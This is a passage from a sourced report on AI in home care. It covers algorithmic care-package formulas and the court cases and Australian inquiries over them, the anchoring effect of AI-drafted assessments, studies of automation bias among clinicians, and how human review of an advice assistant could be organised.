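For each visit, the researchers would then compare what the nurse found, what the worker entered, what the assistant advised and what the worker did. If workers leave out the sleepiness, they need better questions or training. If they enter it and the assistant recommends waiting, the software is at fault. If they receive good advice and don't follow it, the cause may be lack of time, fear of blame or an unanswered phone call.

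The main result should be the share of clients needing same-day help whose care worker sought it before leaving. Hospital admissions would be a poor measure, because visiting nurses would have to act on any emergency they found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the main result from 60% to 75%, the study would need at least 150 clients needing same-day help in each group. If one checked visit in 20 involved such a client, each group would need at least 3,000 nurse visits.

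## Using AI to set the size of a care package

If an AI assistant gives bad advice about a sleepy client, the next worker may notice within hours, but a care package that is too small can leave the client short of care every day until the next assessment. Most software that sets packages uses a fixed formula to turn an assessor's answers into hours or money. Language models are instead used to draft the assessment or care plan, and a person or a formula then sets the amount of care.

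### How answers become hours or money

An assessor visits the client and records how much help she needs with each task on a list. The simplest formulas give every answer a price. The US District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, traced the first steps for a woman it called K.C., who belonged to a Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities:

| Step | Change | Running total |
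|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | – | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software made more additions and deductions to reach her budget for the year. For using the toilet, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and the software supplied the dollar amount.

Other formulas group clients who are expected to need similar amounts of care, and the state then sets an allowance for each group. Arkansas adopted one called Resource Utilization Groups, which uses a questionnaire from interRAI, an international network of researchers.

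A simplified, invented scale shows how grouping scores can affect the 86-year-old woman with dementia. The scale rates each of four tasks from 0 (no help) to 4 (someone else does everything). A total of 0–3 gives one half-hour visit a day, 4–7 gives two, 8–11 gives three, and 12–16 gives four.

| Task | Assessed on an ordinary day | Assessed on a good day |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from a bed or chair | 2 | 1 |
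| Using the toilet | 2 | 2 |
| Washing and dressing | 3 | 3 |
| Eating | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |
| Half-hour visits a day | 3 | 2 |

On the good day she stood up at the first attempt, so the assessor scored one task a point lower, and she lost a third of her care. A client whose total fell from 11 to 10 would have lost no care. A formula like Idaho's avoids these sudden drops because each answer changes the budget by a set amount, whatever the total is.

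### The case for a formula

A formula gives the same hours to any two clients who give the same answers. When a person decides, the hours may also depend on which assessor came, how much money was left that month, and whether the client has a relative who argues well for them. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Australia's health department defends its own formula by saying that funding is limited and that a standard method distributes support consistently and equitably.

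Outsiders can also examine a formula. The lawyer for the Idaho plaintiffs told the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, that once his side had obtained the state's formula, it hired experts to find out how the formula worked and what data it was based on. Experts can't inspect a social worker's judgement this way, so it may take years of records to show that she is consistently less generous to people who don't complain.

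Cost control can benefit clients too, because hours one person does not need could go to someone waiting for care. When Australia's previous home care programme ended in late 2025, its 293,000 clients had A$4.2 billion in unspent funds, about A$14,000 each, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. Supporters of a formula could call that a sign that packages were too large, though the old rules let people save for later needs, and some may have been unable to find a worker to hire.

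A computer works out the funding level in seconds, but the gain in speed is probably smaller than that suggests, because somebody still has to visit the client first. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

### The case for an assessor's discretion

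A form can record whether a client can feed herself. An experienced assessor may also notice that Monday's dinner is still in the fridge. If the form has no place for "can eat but forgets to", a formula based on it will leave out her need for a reminder, but an assessor with discretion can add a lunchtime visit.

A Minnesota appeal shows how much one item can leave out. Nurses stayed awake through the night to monitor the blood sugar of a man with diabetes. In 2016 the agency reassessed him with a new screening tool, which it described as more objective and less open to interpretation. Because his diabetes had no complications, his medical rating changed, and the agency cut his grant to $37,978.25, according to the hearing record from the Minnesota Department of Human Services. But the night-time monitoring may have prevented complications. A nurse who knew him could have raised that possibility,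 but the rating was based only on his condition.

Supporters of discretion can add that a formula never removes human judgement, because somebody still has to decide whether the woman's slow rise from her chair scores 1 or 2. An assessor who believes the woman needs three visits but can't question the result may be tempted to choose the score that produces them. If the assessor does so, the agency has a less accurate record and no sign that its formula went wrong.

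The two sides disagree partly about which errors are worse. A formula repeats the same mistake for everyone with the same unusual need, while assessors' mistakes vary from client to client and favour some over others. Court cases provide plenty of evidence about formulas' mistakes, but little about how the same clients would have fared with assessors deciding alone.

### Arkansas

Nurses assessed how many hours of help people received under Arkansas's Attendant Care programme until the state replaced their assessments with the grouping algorithm. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of the state Supreme Court's decision, people with low incomes and profound physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average. At that rate, someone with 40 hours a week would lose about 17.

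The Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in challenging the new rule's validity. It also held that they did not have to use the department's own appeals process before going to court.

That ruling did not settle whether the algorithm measured need correctly. The 43% figure came from the plaintiffs and covered only their own hours, and people who sue have usually lost more than most. But the court recognised that winning back the hours a year later does not repair the harm to someone who depends on daily help.

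### Idaho

The Idaho case, usually called K.W. v. Armstrong, produced far more detail about how a formula can go wrong. The programme had about 3,600 participants, all adults with developmental disabilities, so its error rates may not apply to older people. Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined the budget software in the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016).

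The state started with 3,512 client records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others held incomplete or unbelievable information, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, or about 21% of the original number. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from the records that survived the first cull.)

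The state replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. But a large sample can still be biased if the missing records differ from the rest, and the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The judge also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found.

State officials estimated that the software set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people, but nobody had checked the real number. The state knew that it should recalculate the formula every year and had not done so, although one manager said that lawyers had advised against testing during the court case. Until the state abolished the option, participants could ask a person to reconsider the software's figure, and 62% of the budgets reconsidered this way rose. The people who asked probably had the strongest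 grounds for an increase, so the software was not necessarily wrong for 62% of all participants.

In its defence, the state showed that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge answered that hundreds of people could still have too little even if the average looked adequate. He ruled that the software's unreliability arbitrarily deprived participants of benefits they were entitled to, which violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

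The judge told Idaho to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the software and test it regularly. He did not forbid formulas or demand a perfect one. He also rejected the argument that the state must ignore its budget when it sets services.

The two sides settled in 2016, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says that the state has yet to replace the system with a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. ACLU of Idaho represents the plaintiffs, so "fair" is its own judgement.

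A formula for setting care budgets can satisfy a court. In 2018 a federal judge let West Virginia apply a revised system to the people who had sued over the old one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. The new system set individual budgets by standards that people could see and understand, and it let them challenge errors.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

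Australia has used a formula nationally to set care funding since November 2025, when it launched Support at Home, its subsidised home care programme. An assessor enters information about the older person in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) numbers the funding levels for ongoing care from 1 to 8.

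The department insists that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site. That describes the technique fairly, but assessors have no more power to correct the result than if it were AI. They gather the information, prepare a support plan and approve some services within the limits the software sets. According to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French report on the system, they cannot override the software's decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate.

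#### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. A government guide from May 2025 allowed them to adjust its results, HelloCare reports. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the decision to remove the override had already been made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, as a Senate inquiry later heard. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email in which officials circulated agreed points about override on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch. Lynda Henderson, who was on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the finished system was a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

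The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm does not replace assessors because it relies on what they record (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The department has also attributed wrong results to assessors' entries (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*). Assessors' mistakes will cause some wrong results, and better training could prevent these. But if every answer is accurate and the funding level is still too low, the fault lies in the rules, and the assessor has no entry to correct.

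The department later added a function for editing completed assessments, which an expert called a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing is useful for correcting mistakes, but it is a risky substitute for an override because an assessor who disagrees with the result may change accurate answers until they get a result they agree with.

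#### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who oversees federal agencies, found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably and had not adequately explained how the answers produce the results. According to EconoTimes, the department had also not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that miscalculated people's debts to the government. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a route to review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

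The department had also not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report by The Guardian. This weakens the simplest argument for letting assessors override the algorithm, since an unqualified assessor might replace a reasonable result with a worse one.

Anderson, the Ombudsman, concluded that a reasonable person would not be confident that the system was fair and consistent, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He did not test whether the funding levels were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the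 trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Complaint numbers are not a substitute for the missing error rate. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that requests for review rose almost sixfold. Some of that rise may reflect publicity or a larger programme. The Older Person's Advocacy Network handled about 7,500 enquiries about home support in the tool's first three months, roughly 50% more than in the previous quarter, but HelloCare (2026) notes that not all of them concerned the algorithm. The share of reviewed decisions that changed would be more informative.

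One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. Even the right funding level would not have helped her during that time. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The algorithm helps determine who is at the back of this queue, although it did not create the queue itself.

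#### The position in late 2026

Assessors still cannot override the result. They can refer a complex case to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. He recommended changing the law to let the people who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department merely noted the recommendation.

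A Senate committee has also called for a law that would allow humans to intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics. An assessor who can correct a result before it takes effect may spare a client months of too little care, while a review begins only after the client has received the decision and objected to it.

The government has promised a narrower remedy. It plans to allow human intervention when a funding level or priority is "clearly incorrect", in the words of Ageing Australia, a providers' association that welcomed the plan. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Depending on how officials define those terms, a client who receives level 4 but should be at level 5 might not qualify. Many such errors could add up to more lost care than a few large ones.

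The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, though it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

### When a language model writes the first draft

In England, the Department of Health and Social Care says that care organisations already use generative AI to create care plans and assessments, but that evidence for truly personalised plans is "currently limited". A language model can describe details of a person's daily life, such as what is in the fridge or a forgotten dinner, but nobody can trace the wording of its draft back to a published rule, as they could with a formula's result.

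A draft can affect a client's hours without recommending any. In Rickman's tests, for example, one summary described a woman as "independent" when she had the same recorded needs as a man. If a draft states that a client "gets up independently", an assessor may score that task 1 instead of the 2 she would have given from her own observation. On the invented scale above, the lower score would remove the client's lunchtime visit.

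People's judgments tend to stay close to the first number or description they see, even when they mean to judge for themselves. Psychologists call this anchoring. An assessor who starts from an AI draft may look for signs that confirm it, skip questions it seems to answer, or only partly correct its errors. Accepting the draft also takes less effort than changing it.

Suppliers present the draft as a benefit for the same reason. techUK's *The Best Public Sector AI May Be the AI People Barely Notice*, a guest article for the British technology trade body, says that an AI draft gives assessors in continuing care "a stronger starting point". It adds that assessors can challenge the draft and that their feedback can improve the technology. But if an assessor approves a wrong draft because it anchored her, the system records her approval as evidence that the draft was right.

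An agency could measure how much an AI draft influences its assessors by showing them all the same filmed visit and case notes. Half of them, chosen at random, would first see a draft proposing 7 hours a week, and the others a draft proposing 14. Suppose the first group chose an average of 9 hours and the second 12. The drafts differed by 7 hours and the decisions by 3, so 3/7, or about 43%, of the difference between the drafts carried over into the decisions. A result near zero would mean that the assessors had judged for themselves. The Swindon pilot measured time saved, so its results cannot be used to estimate this influence.

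The simplest protection is to have the assessor score each task during the visit and save her scores before the software shows its draft. The draft should give the evidence for each statement, such as "needed two attempts to stand, worker's note, Tuesday", and leave a gap where there is no evidence. It should not suggest a number of hours. The draft will save less time this way than intended, but the assessor can still use it for the write-up.

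Pre-filled forms need the same care even when no language model fills them in. Australia's tool carries over information from a person's initial screening. An assessor who sees "walks without help" already entered may leave it unchanged, even if the answer came from a phone call on a good day.

### Evidence that would show fair allocation

A formula that gives the same hours for the same answers can still be unfair, because the answers or the hours attached to them may be wrong. The first test is whether two assessors who visit the same client separately put her in the same group. If their scores often differ by a point or two, many clients near a boundary between groups get more or fewer hours by chance. An agency could then give a second assessment to anyone who scores within a point of a boundary.

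Next, to test the amounts, an independent panel would assess a random sample of clients without knowing what the tool had granted, then compare its amounts with the tool's. The sample must include people who never complained, since Idaho's 62% came only from people who had asked for a review. About 860 clients would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within two percentage points. The panel should count packages that are too large as errors, as well as those that are too small.

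Developers often base care package amounts on what past clients received, which can preserve old unfairness. If a woman's daughter provided most of her care unpaid, public records show a low cost, and a formula based on those records will produce a small package for a woman with the same needs and no daughter. Auditors should therefore compare unmet need across groups: people who live alone, people with dementia, people who speak little English, and people in each region. They should also ask for a reason for every deduction, such as the $3,190.68 that Idaho's software took off K.C.'s budget for her age.

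A randomised trial could compare three ways of setting care packages: a formula alone, a formula that assessors can change if they give written reasons, and assessors' own judgement. All three groups should have the same average budget per client, so that no method seems fairer only because more money was spent. After three months, researchers who did not know which method had set each package would record missed meals, falls, time spent in wet clothing and hours of unpaid help from relatives. If the formula that assessors can change left fewer people in serious need than the formula alone, at the same cost, that would be a strong argument against letting software make the final decision.

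### Explanation and appeal

A client who loses hours needs to know which answer changed, why it changed and what difference it made. In Idaho, a federal appeals court found that one notice did not specify why people's budgets had fallen, and it upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without proper notice, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

Judge Winmill then rejected the state's third attempt, because a box on the form ran together changes that the assessor had observed and changes that she had "verified" through someone else. A client could not dispute a source that the notice did not name. For the 86-year-old woman, an adequate notice might read:

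> Last year you needed someone's help to get up from a chair. This year the assessor recorded that you can get up if someone stands nearby, because she saw you do it once on 3 March. Your total fell from 8 to 7, so your visits fell from three a day to two.

She or her daughter could point out that 3 March was a good day. To check the rest, they need the completed score sheet and the rules that turn scores into hours. Idaho had refused to let clients use the assessment booklet at hearings, partly because the publisher held the copyright. Assessors copied scores from it by hand to three worksheets, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The judge ruled that keeping the booklet out of hearings violated due process. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) separately covered the right to inspect and copy information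 about how the state set budgets.

The same dispute arose again over a newer assessment tool, whose publisher barred Medicaid clients from seeing the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge found that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). A council that buys such a tool should settle clients' access to the manual in the contract, before any client appeals.

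Clients also need to know what they have to prove. Idaho raised a budget on appeal only if "health and safety" required it, but neither the law nor the state's regulations defined the phrase. The two managers who reviewed appeals used their own judgement, and the state did not tell people why they had lost. The settlement required a written standard, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

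Even with good paperwork, many people who depend on care cannot manage an appeal themselves. Almost 39% of the Idaho participants had no legal guardian or conservator. One service coordinator, who arranged clients' services, said most of her clients could not read the notice and that a hearing usually took two to four hours. Coordinators received no specific pay for helping with appeals. The judge therefore ordered the state to plan how it would find a competent person to help each participant before it confirmed a cut. Older people with dementia are likely to need the same help.

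The person who hears the appeal must be able to change the result. In Idaho, the hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back, but could not alter a budget. In Australia, a review can take up to 90 days, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for reviews that older people can use. The woman should keep her three visits while she waits. If she loses, the council will have paid for some extra half-hours, but if it cuts the visits first, she could go without lunch for three months.

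Home care workers can supply some of the best evidence in an appeal, because they see the client on ordinary days as well as good ones. Two weeks of notes such as "took two goes to get out of the chair" would support the woman's case far better than two weeks of "all fine". The agency should give her or her representative copies of those notes, and tell workers that describing a client's difficulties accurately may help that client keep their care.

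## Whether human reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes

Contributors to Lacey's briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence widely supported having a person check AI output (a "human in the loop"), but they asked what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in a busy service. They also asked how much auditing AI output needs and how a record should show that a person made the final judgement.

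*Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports on a survey of 26 leaders by the charity Care England and its partners. AI had added to the leaders' administrative work because they had to check its output for accuracy, bias and completeness. Some American companies that run housing for older people also make the reviewer answerable. Joe Jedlowski, the chief executive of one, told Senior Housing News that if your name is on a decision, "you still have to own the outcome". Being answerable gives reviewers a reason to check carefully, but not the time or information to do so.

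### What each reviewer can see

Four kinds of people might review an assistant's advice, and each of them can see different mistakes:

| Reviewer | What they can see | Errors they could catch | Errors they would often miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | The client, during the visit | An invented or outdated fact | Poor medical reasoning |
| Agency manager | The note, the advice and the care plan | Advice that contradicts the plan | Poor medical reasoning, or a symptom missing from the note |
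| Nurse or doctor | The same records, and the client if they phone or visit | Advice too slow for the symptoms | A symptom missing from the note, unless they ask |
| Later auditor | Many records, and what happened afterwards | The same mistake across many clients | Anything that nobody recorded |

Suppose the assistant responds to the 86-year-old woman's sleepiness with "Encourage fluids and mention it at the next visit." The worker can see the woman drift off mid-sentence but may not know what that means. The manager sees the word "sleepy" and advice that looks sensible. A nurse would probably know that new sleepiness needs attention the same day, and could phone to ask whether the woman wakes fully. An auditor might discover six weeks later that four other drowsy clients received the same advice, but that discovery would help only future clients, not this woman.

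The mistake in that advice is a missing phone call, and omissions are common. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. As with summaries, a reviewer can't find an omission by checking whether each line is right. She has to decide what the client needs first, then compare her answer with the assistant's.

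### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial to measure it in doctors using ChatGPT-4o. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI and question its answers, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

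Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained errors in three cases, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group's average appears to include three cases with correct advice, so the drop on the cases with errors was probably larger. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

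*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether a warning could reduce the effect. The 72 doctors, who had AI training, received ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A light like this could help a nurse spot a misread protocol. But if the worker left out the client's sleepiness, all three models would rate the advice against the same incomplete note, and the light might well be green.

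*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports how often doctors resisted a wrong answer from an AI system. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

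That figure leaves out the cases in which the doctor's first answer was also wrong. The study's counts imply that the software was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor's first answer was right in 48 of these, and the final answer was still right in 31. In the other 44, the doctor's first answer was wrong, and so was the final answer. The doctors therefore finished with the right answer in only about a third of the decisions where the software was wrong.

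Doctors also kept their own right answer less often when they thought at least one source supported the software's wrong answer (8 of 23 decisions) than when they thought none did (23 of 25). These numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly. Still, a home care assistant could mislead a nurse in the same way by accurately quoting an agency protocol that does not fit the client. Other kinds of explanation may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

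Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
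|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists could check the prediction against the tissue image. That fits a pattern described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, that people defer more to advice when it is harder to verify. A nurse at a desk with a one-line note about porridge has much less to check the assistant's advice against.

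Everyday practice may also differ from these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's errors.

### Nurses, trainees and lay people

No published trial appears to have tested whether home care workers catch an AI assistant's mistakes. The nearest evidence is *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, in which 223 doctors and nurses judged from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. They worked first alone and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

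In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) reports that correct advice raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold, while wrong advice made decisions significantly less accurate. Staff with more work experience were harder to mislead. In an earlier wound study, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking et al. made half of the recommendations wrong and did not warn participants that they could be. Agencies should warn their staff that the software can be wrong, and should never use software with an error rate that high.

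In Tajima's simulation, advice to inexperienced nurses on complex tasks had to be about 89% accurate to keep errors from wrong advice below 10%. But the data on how far people rely on AI came from members of the public predicting the outcome of speed dates, so an agency should not use 89% as a safety standard.

Lay people seem easier to mislead than doctors. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors with an AI that diagnoses skin conditions. With plain-language explanations from the AI, lay people's accuracy improved by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The doctors' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. A home care worker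 with 75 hours of training probably falls between the lay people and the students.

Even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before deciding for themselves. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this order with 240 trainee teachers. A third worked without AI. The others chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, six of them with misleading AI advice. Half of these trainees recorded their own choice before seeing the advice. When the advice was misleading, their odds of getting both the plan and the reason right were 1.9 times those of the trainees who saw the advice first.

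When the advice was good, the trainees who judged first did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Judging first may therefore reduce the benefit of good advice. In home care that would be a reasonable trade-off, provided that the worker's first judgement can never delay an emergency instruction.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Results like these support Ben Green's conclusion that people are mostly unable to do the checking that oversight policies expect of them. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because a government can adopt one on the promise that a person will catch its mistakes. The reviewer may then take the blame for errors the government or the supplier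 could have prevented.

This could happen in home care. A council might buy an assistant that misses one urgent case in ten after the supplier promises that a nurse will review all its advice. The nurse might then have 60 records to approve in a morning. If a client died, the inquiry might examine why the nurse approved the advice but not why the council bought the assistant.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before they go ahead. He does not conclude that they should simply remove the reviewer.

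The best reply is that imperfect checking still prevents harm, because without the nurse every wrong answer would reach the worker unchallenged. Clients can also suffer when a person sees a mistake but has no power to correct it, as with Australia's funding tool. Green also holds AI to a standard of evidence that current practice has not met, since hardly anyone has measured how often an on-call manager gives a care worker bad advice.

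Agencies should keep human reviewers, but their presence does not justify buying a weaker assistant. An agency should set the assistant's required accuracy as if no one would review its output, and treat review as additional protection. When estimating that protection, it should count only the errors that its own reviewers have been shown to catch.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an assistant gives advice on 10,000 visits and is wrong on 5% of them, or 500. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 300, and 200 reach clients. If reviewers did only as well as the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, about 330 would reach clients. Some of these errors would be harmless, but the agency would not know in advance which ones.

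Halving the assistant's error rate to 2.5% would cut the number of errors that reach clients from 200 to 100. With the original assistant, reviewers would have to catch 80% of errors, instead of 60%, to achieve the same reduction. Wu and colleagues warn that people may become less watchful as a model becomes more accurate, which would reduce the benefit. But the catch rate would have to fall from 60% to 20% to cancel the benefit entirely, so a more accurate assistant is likely to help even if reviewers become somewhat less watchful.

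The 60% figure also depends on reviewers being able to see the errors. If 200 of the 500 errors occur because the worker left something out, a nurse who only reads the notes can catch at most 300, and would have to catch them all to reach 60%. Phoning the worker could uncover some of the other 200.

Reviewers can also wrongly overrule good advice. If they do this on 4% of the 9,500 visits where the assistant was right, they make 380 new mistakes, more than the 300 they correct. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study, 101 American doctors did better with AI than without it but often left out valuable recommendations it had given them. An agency can limit the damage by allowing anyone to make a response more urgent but only a nurse or doctor to make it less urgent.

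### The staff time that review needs

The agency with 1,000 clients and 58 alerts a day would have needed about five hours to check them at five minutes each. Five minutes is enough to read the record, but a proper review also includes a call to the worker or the family and a written decision, and could easily take ten minutes. At that rate, the alerts would take almost 9.7 hours a day, or about 68 hours a week, which is nearly two full-time posts before allowing for holidays or sickness. Eight of the 58 alerts are correct, so a nurse spends about 72 minutes reviewing alerts for each client they help to find.

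Alerts would also tend to arrive together, because so many clients need help getting up. If half the alerts came between seven and ten in the morning, one nurse would have 180 minutes to handle 29 alerts that need 290 minutes of work. The last clients in the queue would wait almost two hours. A manager who plans staffing from the daily total would miss this backlog.

If the agency gives the nurse only two hours a day for all 58, each alert gets about two minutes. At that speed the nurse would probably approve whatever is on the screen. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automation research, according to which people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. An agency that can't provide the ten minutes should either raise the alert threshold and openly accept that it will miss more people, or do without the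 software.

### A working arrangement

The following arrangement suits an agency whose assistant raises alerts and advises workers on how urgently to seek help. Most of its steps rest on reasoning, because researchers have tested few of them:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The worker and the reviewer record a judgement before they see the advice | Experiments with trainee teachers, lay people and doctors, but not care workers |
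| A named reviewer can see the records and speak to the worker | Indirect: people check advice better when they can verify it |
| The worker can call for help without the assistant's agreement | Indirect: a trial of access to a nurse by message |
| Response times and night cover | Reasoning |
| Logged overrides | Reasoning |
| Checks on clients with no alert | Indirect: studies in which people took silence as reassurance |
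| Incident reports and conditions for switching off | Reasoning |

The agency first puts a named clinician, usually a nurse, and a named substitute on the rota for every shift. The clinician needs access to the care plan, the current medication list and the last two weeks of visit notes, and must be able to phone the client's GP practice. A small agency could share a nurse with neighbouring agencies.

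During the visit, the worker looks at the client and chooses one of four levels: no concern, someone should know, someone should help today, or emergency. The app displays the assistant's advice only after the worker has chosen. If the worker's level and the advice differ, the more urgent one applies. An instruction to call 999 appears immediately, whatever the worker has entered so far.

Every screen has buttons for the reviewer, 111 and 999. The worker never has to finish a form or explain herself before she uses them, and the agency does not count her calls against her. The app passes everything else to the reviewer, with a deadline that depends on the urgency. The agency might set these times:

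| Urgency | Response | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The worker calls 999, then tells the reviewer | – |
| Before the worker leaves | The reviewer phones within 10 minutes | The substitute has 5 minutes, then the worker calls 111 |
| Today | The reviewer phones within two hours | The app alerts the substitute |
| By the next visit | The reviewer reads the note the same day | The concern moves to the top of the next day's list |

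The ten-minute limit is based on the length of the visit. In a half-hour visit, a worker who notices something after the wash may have only 15 minutes left.

The reviewer reads the worker's own words and chooses a level before opening the assistant's advice. If the reviewer and the assistant disagree, or the note has too little detail to judge, the reviewer phones the worker. The software then saves the original advice, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. If a nurse approves 200 pieces of advice in a row from an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, about ten of them were probably wrong. But a high number of overrides does not prove that review works, because a nurse who rejects one answer in 20 at random will catch only about one error in 20. The agency has to compare the overrides with what later happened to the clients.

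The agency should decide separately what the assistant may do at night. There are fewer visits then, but GP practices are closed, and the only person on call may be a manager without clinical training. If the agency can't provide a clinician at night, it should turn off everything except the emergency instructions and direct other questions to 111.

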